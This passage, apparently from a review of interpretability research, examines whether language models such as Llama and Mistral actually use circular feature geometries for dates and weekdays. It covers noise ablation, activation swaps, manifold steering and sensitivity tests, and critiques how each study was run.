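Berdnikov and Liokumovich believe theirs is the first example of a curved feature manifold with more than one dimension that doesn't split into simpler features. Tiblias and colleagues had already published their sphere of cities, so the claim holds only if the cities don't count. There is a case for that:

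| | Cities | Night sky |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, with 2 to 3 billion parameters | Seven, with 32 to 235 billion |
| Input to the map | The whole activation | Usually eight principal components |
| Held out | Prompts chosen at random | Each object in turn |
| Sphere against flat map | A lead smaller than the sphere's head start | No trace of the flat map's east–west coordinate |

The fits for the cities and the night sky are about equally tight. On a sphere, stress is roughly a third of the variance that the map leaves unexplained, so the map of cities would explain about 65 to 70 per cent of the variance, near the lower end of the range for the sky. The night sky is the stronger case because of how Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested it. The same tests would work for cities, with whole countries or continents left out of the fit.

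## Testing whether the model uses the shape

A good fit, even one that survives every control, shows only that a linear map can decode a concept in that shape. Two further questions require changing the activations and watching what happens to the output:

- Does the model answer worse when someone disturbs the subspace that contains the shape?
- Do positions between the observed values mean anything, such as the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday on a ring of weekdays?

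The answers can differ. A model might depend heavily on its seven weekday positions and still have no use for the arcs between them.

### Adding noise to the plane of dates

Tiblias and colleagues tested the first of these by adding noise. Among their three main models, the three highest accuracies all belonged to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on `date`, `date_season` and `time_of_day_phase`, so they used those. They fitted SMDS, drew random noise ε in the projected space, and mapped it back into the activation x at the expression token in the first layer:

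x′ = x + W⁻¹ε.

Each of the m coordinates of ε has variance σ². The model then finished the prompt as usual, and the researchers measured how often it still gave the right name.

Accuracy fell gradually as the noise grew, and even noise in only two dimensions lowered it. The noise also damaged the ring of dates at the last prompt token, although a vaguely ordered shape reappeared there in later layers. Noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect on accuracy if the subspace had fewer than 100 dimensions.

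The noise reduced performance least on the clock-time task, even when it covered all 3,072 dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, since noise added at the minutes leaves the hour intact. The model can therefore mostly do the task without the circle of clock times that SMDS finds at the expression token.

They chose the first layer because noise in later layers had a weaker effect. They attribute this to information spreading quickly to other tokens, from which the model can rebuild what the noise destroyed. That is plausible, but it means the experiment provides the least evidence about the later layers. In the first layer, the activation at "January" mostly reflects the word itself, so the noise may simply have made the month hard to recognize.

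### Whether the noise was the same size

Tiblias and colleagues describe the noise in random subspaces as equivalent to the noise in the SMDS subspace, but the only measure of its size they give is σ². Equal values of σ² don't guarantee that the activation is disturbed equally, because σ² measures the noise before W⁻¹ maps it into the activation.

In the earlier example of four seasons, W multiplied one entry of the activation by about 0.5 and another by 9.6. Mapping back reverses this, so one unit of noise in the projection moves the first entry by about 2 and the second by about 0.1. If all the activations were ten times as large, W would be about ten times as small, and the same σ² would produce a disturbance ten times as long. In a random subspace with perpendicular axes of unit length, the disturbance wouldn't change.

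The comparison with the full space has a simpler problem, which is that the amount of noise differs. With unit axes, noise in m dimensions has a typical length of σ√m, which is 1.4σ for two dimensions and 55σ for all 3,072. With the same σ², the full-space noise is therefore about 39 times as long as noise in a random plane, so it is likely to do more damage.

The tested range of σ², from 0.5 to 50, also matters because the circle of dates has a radius of only 1. In two dimensions, the typical displacement was therefore one radius at the weakest setting and ten at the strongest. A displacement of one radius is already enough to make many dates look like dates from another season. A displacement of ten radii puts the activation far from any real date, where a model might fail for reasons unrelated to dates.

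Rescaling every disturbance to the same length would make the comparison fairer, but a random subspace would still be a weak control. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random 100-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 3 per cent of the squared length of any particular direction, so noise in it would barely disturb the representation of the date, whatever shape the dates form. Noise in a plane that encodes something else about the same token would be a stronger control.

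### Why noise can't identify a circle

Even if the noise sizes had matched perfectly, the experiment would show only that the model needs information from the plane that SMDS found. It wouldn't show that the model needs the dates to be arranged in a circle, because noise would destroy the information in any arrangement, including twelve separate clusters or a ring of months in alphabetical order.

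Tiblias and colleagues added noise only in the subspaces from their ordinary fits. Testing whether the model uses the circular shape would require comparing disturbances within the plane. For example, one could move activations around the circle in some trials and towards or away from its centre in others, always by the same distance. If the angle encodes the date, moving around the circle should reduce the model's accuracy more. One could also rotate every date a quarter of the way around the circle and check whether the model treats January as April.

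### Fit and accuracy

Tiblias and colleagues' second argument that models use these shapes is that better fits go with more accurate answers. For the three instruction-tuned Llama models, the only ones with above-chance accuracy overall, the fit score and the accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.513 (p = 0.017) and a Pearson correlation of 0.560 (p = 0.008). But across the three main models, each from a different family, the Spearman correlation was −0.034. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that most models organize the information well, but some have trouble using it when they generate an answer.

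The correlation for the Llama models mostly reflects differences between tasks. Its p-values match a sample of 21 pairs, or seven tasks for each of three models. Without `date_temperature`, which SMDS can't score reliably, the published cross-validation scores and accuracies give a Spearman correlation of about 0.49, close to the reported figure. Six of those 21 pairs come from seasons and phases of the day. Their fit scores are very high because these tasks use four clusters and the question names the category. Llama models also answer these tasks fairly well. The correlation is only about 0.12 among the other 15 pairs and is negative among these six.

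Comparing models on the same task gives little support either:

| Model | Fit score for dates | Accuracy on `date` |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2.909 | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.502 | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.483 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.267 | 36% |

The two smaller Llama models have almost identical circles, but one answers twice as many questions correctly. Qwen has the best circle and the lowest accuracy.

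The fits also exclude every prompt that the model got wrong. A more direct test would keep those prompts and check whether, within one model and one task, dates land further from their proper places when the model answers wrongly. Even a positive result would show only a correlation, since a confusing prompt could both distort the circle and cause the wrong answer.

### Swapping one weekday for another

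In 2024, Engels and colleagues had already tried a more specific intervention than adding noise. They replaced one day or month with another inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models processed problems such as "Two days from Monday is".

1. They reduced the activations at the word "Monday" to their top five principal components and trained a circular probe on them.
2. They moved the activation to the position of another day on the probe's circle, such as Thursday.
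3. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no other copy of "Monday" at that token could influence the answer.
4. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer, Wednesday, to the new one, Saturday.

They did this for all 49 weekday problems and all 144 month problems, with every possible replacement. In early layers, changing the position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing the five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

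The plane they had found with a sparse autoencoder, without using labels, worked nearly as well as a probe trained on the labels. On layer 8 of Mistral, the plane moved the preference by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe. (Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words.) When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the plane still moved the preference by 2.32, while the probe had almost no effect. This suggests that the probe had partly fitted incidental features of layer 8.

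This is much stronger evidence than the noise experiment, because the models gave the answer that matched the new day instead of just becoming less accurate. Two dimensions are evidently enough to determine which day the later layers use. However, the swaps used only the positions of the seven days or twelve months, so they don't test the rest of the circle.

Engels and colleagues then moved the activation over a grid of positions in the plane, from the centre out to twice the radius, and recorded Mistral's top answer at each. The answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits both a continuous ring and seven separate states, each with its own wedge of the plane. The top answer alone can't distinguish the two, because a map with seven possible answers has sharp borders either way.

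### Adding months without turning the circle

A model may read its input from a circle without using the circle to calculate. Interventions by Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition (8 + 6 = 14, so February). A model that calculated with the circle would instead start at August's position, 240 degrees, and rotate half a turn to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, February's position.

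Replacing August with May changes the answer to November in both cases. The two cases differ in their intermediate steps, since only ordinary addition passes through 14. The swaps therefore show that the models take the starting month from the plane, but not what they do with it afterwards.

Engels and colleagues also report a result that fits ordinary addition better than rotation. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well on the month problems but failed almost all bare modular sums, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7). A general routine for rotating circles should help with both, although the models may just have been unfamiliar with the notation.

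Small networks trained only on modular addition calculate with circles, so a transformer can learn to use rotation. In a large language model, rotation is one of several hypotheses about how the model calculates. SMDS can't distinguish between them because it measures how the values are arranged, not the operations on them.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of the curve between the observed values. Steering means changing a model's activations to influence its output. The usual method moves an activation in a straight line, which cuts across the middle of a ring, but they moved it along the curve.

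The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They took activations from layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and averaged those for questions with the same correct answer. Then they drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages in order.

They also drew a curve through the model's outputs, each a list of probabilities for the possible answers and for everything else combined. They took the square root of each probability, which makes the straight-line distance between two lists a standard measure of how much they differ. For weekdays, the outputs also formed a ring. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days such as Thursday and Saturday.

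Distances along the two curves matched closely, while straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well:

| Concept | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for the curves are weaker evidence than they seem, because two curves of quite different shapes would still give a high correlation. Both curves pass through the values in label order, so the distance between two values along either curve grows with the number of values in between. Fitting a spline through the values in a scrambled order would show how much of the 0.999 correlation comes from this shared ordering.

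To steer the model, they moved the activations from each value to each of the others in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for changes to the activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. These changes traced the bend in the activations.

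The order of the days is expected, because the curve from Monday to Thursday has to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The smooth shift in probability from each day to the next is more interesting, because it suggests that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is a meaningful state for the model. But few layers remain after layer 28 to transform the activation, so a gradual change in the activation will tend to produce a gradual change in the probabilities even if the model never uses halfway points.

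### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim challenged the idea that the ring of weekdays is continuous in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026). They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and built the ring in the same way, with a spline through the seven averages. Their main change was to steer at layer 2, on the weekday itself, so that nearly the whole network could respond.

They also used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", because arithmetic questions require the name of a day as the answer, which could by itself force the model into one of seven states. The model gave the seven names a total of 74 per cent of the probability at the answer in the arithmetic prompts, and 2 per cent at the end of the ordinary sentences.

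In Llama, steering around the ring at a constant speed at layer 2 changed the output in steps. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 changed it more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found the same difference with the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, so it isn't due to the prompts. On those questions, the output changed in steps when they steered the weekday at layer 2 and smoothly when they steered the answer at layer 28. The steps were more pronounced when there were more layers between the steering and the measurement.

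Gupta and colleagues next measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at a late layer. Earlier studies had found that models respond less to small changes around naturally occurring activations than around artificial ones. If so, a continuous ring should have low sensitivity all the way round. In Llama, they instead found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day, stretching inwards and outwards from the ring.

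The size of the effect depends greatly on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them:

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the space of the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
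| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large in Llama and Mistral for changes around the ring. For all directions combined, the measure on which the picture of the spokes is based, it is only 12 per cent in Llama and almost zero in GPT-2 XL. So the evidence for spokes is good in Llama and Mistral but weak in GPT-2 XL.

To test whether the steps merely reflect changes in how likely the names of the days are as the next word, Gupta and colleagues removed those names from the output. The effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained. The same pattern appeared in random sets of other words and was strongest in words unrelated to weekdays.

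The argument from sensitivity has an acknowledged gap. Researchers don't yet know what causes the regions of low sensitivity, or whether these regions reliably mark naturally occurring activations. The spline is also a guess about the route between two days. If the true route bends differently, the high sensitivity between days could come from the spline leaving it.

### Looking for something between the days

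If the arcs between days mean something, some text should produce activations that lie on them. The obvious candidate is text that mentions the time of day, since late Monday should be close to early Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. In the activations at the weekday, the hour varied mostly along the first principal component and the day along the second and third. The main axis for the hour was at an angle of 88 degrees to the plane of the ring of days, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

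They did reproduce the shifts towards neighbouring days, but these were at most 6.3 degrees. If each day's 24 hours filled its seventh of the circle, midnight would be almost 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as the reproduced ones.

A steering experiment then tested whether the small shifts matter by moving the activation at "Wednesday", in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", up to halfway towards the next or previous day and calculating the hour that the model predicted. On a continuous ring, halfway would correspond to 12 hours, but the prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally long step off the ring, in the direction separating late times from early ones, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the method can detect a change in the hour. Llama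 therefore stores the hour somewhere other than around the ring.

Uncertainty might also place an activation between two days, as with a flight that leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 6,720 prompts like this, with the two days one, two or three days apart, and read the activation at the full stop. As the odds approached even, the activations moved along the line from one day to the centre of the ring, rather than around the ring towards the other day.

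The distances help to rule out a simple blend of the two days. An equal mixture would lie halfway along the straight line between them. This midpoint is closer to the centre than a single day is, by 10 per cent for neighbouring days, 38 per cent for days two apart and 78 per cent for days three apart. The measured activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer. For days two or three apart, the activations also formed two groups, one for each day. Neighbouring days were too close together for the groups to separate clearly. Unfortunately, those are the pairs for which a continuous ring gives the most natural prediction.

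The last test used 49,678 excerpts of web text, each ending in the name of a day. At first, the activations at layer 28 overlapped too heavily to look like seven clusters. The activations for a given day were spread over 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart.

Seven clear clusters appeared only after a correction. For each excerpt, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes equally in all seven days, but keeps any rotation around the ring. The spread fell to 0.23 of the radius. Context therefore mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it.

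This is reasonable evidence that ordinary text doesn't fill the arcs, but the test makes clusters likely because every excerpt ends in one of seven words, and the activation at a word strongly reflects that word. Text that implies a time between two days without naming either would be a harder test. But that test would have to use the activation at a different token, and in these excerpts the ring had shrunk to roughly a tenth of its size at the tokens after the weekday.

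### Circles made of clusters

These results complicate the choice between the circular and cluster templates. The weekdays in Llama behave like separate states, but they also have an order, which the cluster template ignores. The circular template would therefore probably fit them better, even with enough dimensions for seven equidistant clusters. This better fit would establish the order of the days but provide no information about the arcs between them, because SMDS compares only distances between labelled values.

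Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be an especially favourable case for separate states because the concept has only seven values. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Calendar dates fall between these cases, with 365 values but only 12 month names.

The fit scores for dates are too low to settle the matter. Suppose that a model ignored the exact date and recorded only which of k equal parts of the year it fell in, placing the k clusters evenly around a circle. If dates are spread evenly over the year, the stress on the circular template for individual dates would be

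S = 2(1 − c²), where c = sin(π/2k) / (π/2k).

| Clusters on the circle | Fit score with the circular template |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 4.5 |

The circle of dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores 2.268, about the same as four perfectly tight clusters, one for each season. Six such clusters would score higher than the dates did in any bootstrap sample. The activations could equally contain a continuous but noisy circle, since noise lowers the score just as grouping dates together does.

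One could tell these apart by checking, on new prompts, whether the projected positions move steadily from 1 January to 31 January or all land around the same angle. If they move steadily, a researcher could then steer from January towards February at an early layer and check whether the model behaves as if the date were getting later in the month. Only the steering would show whether the model uses the positions in between.
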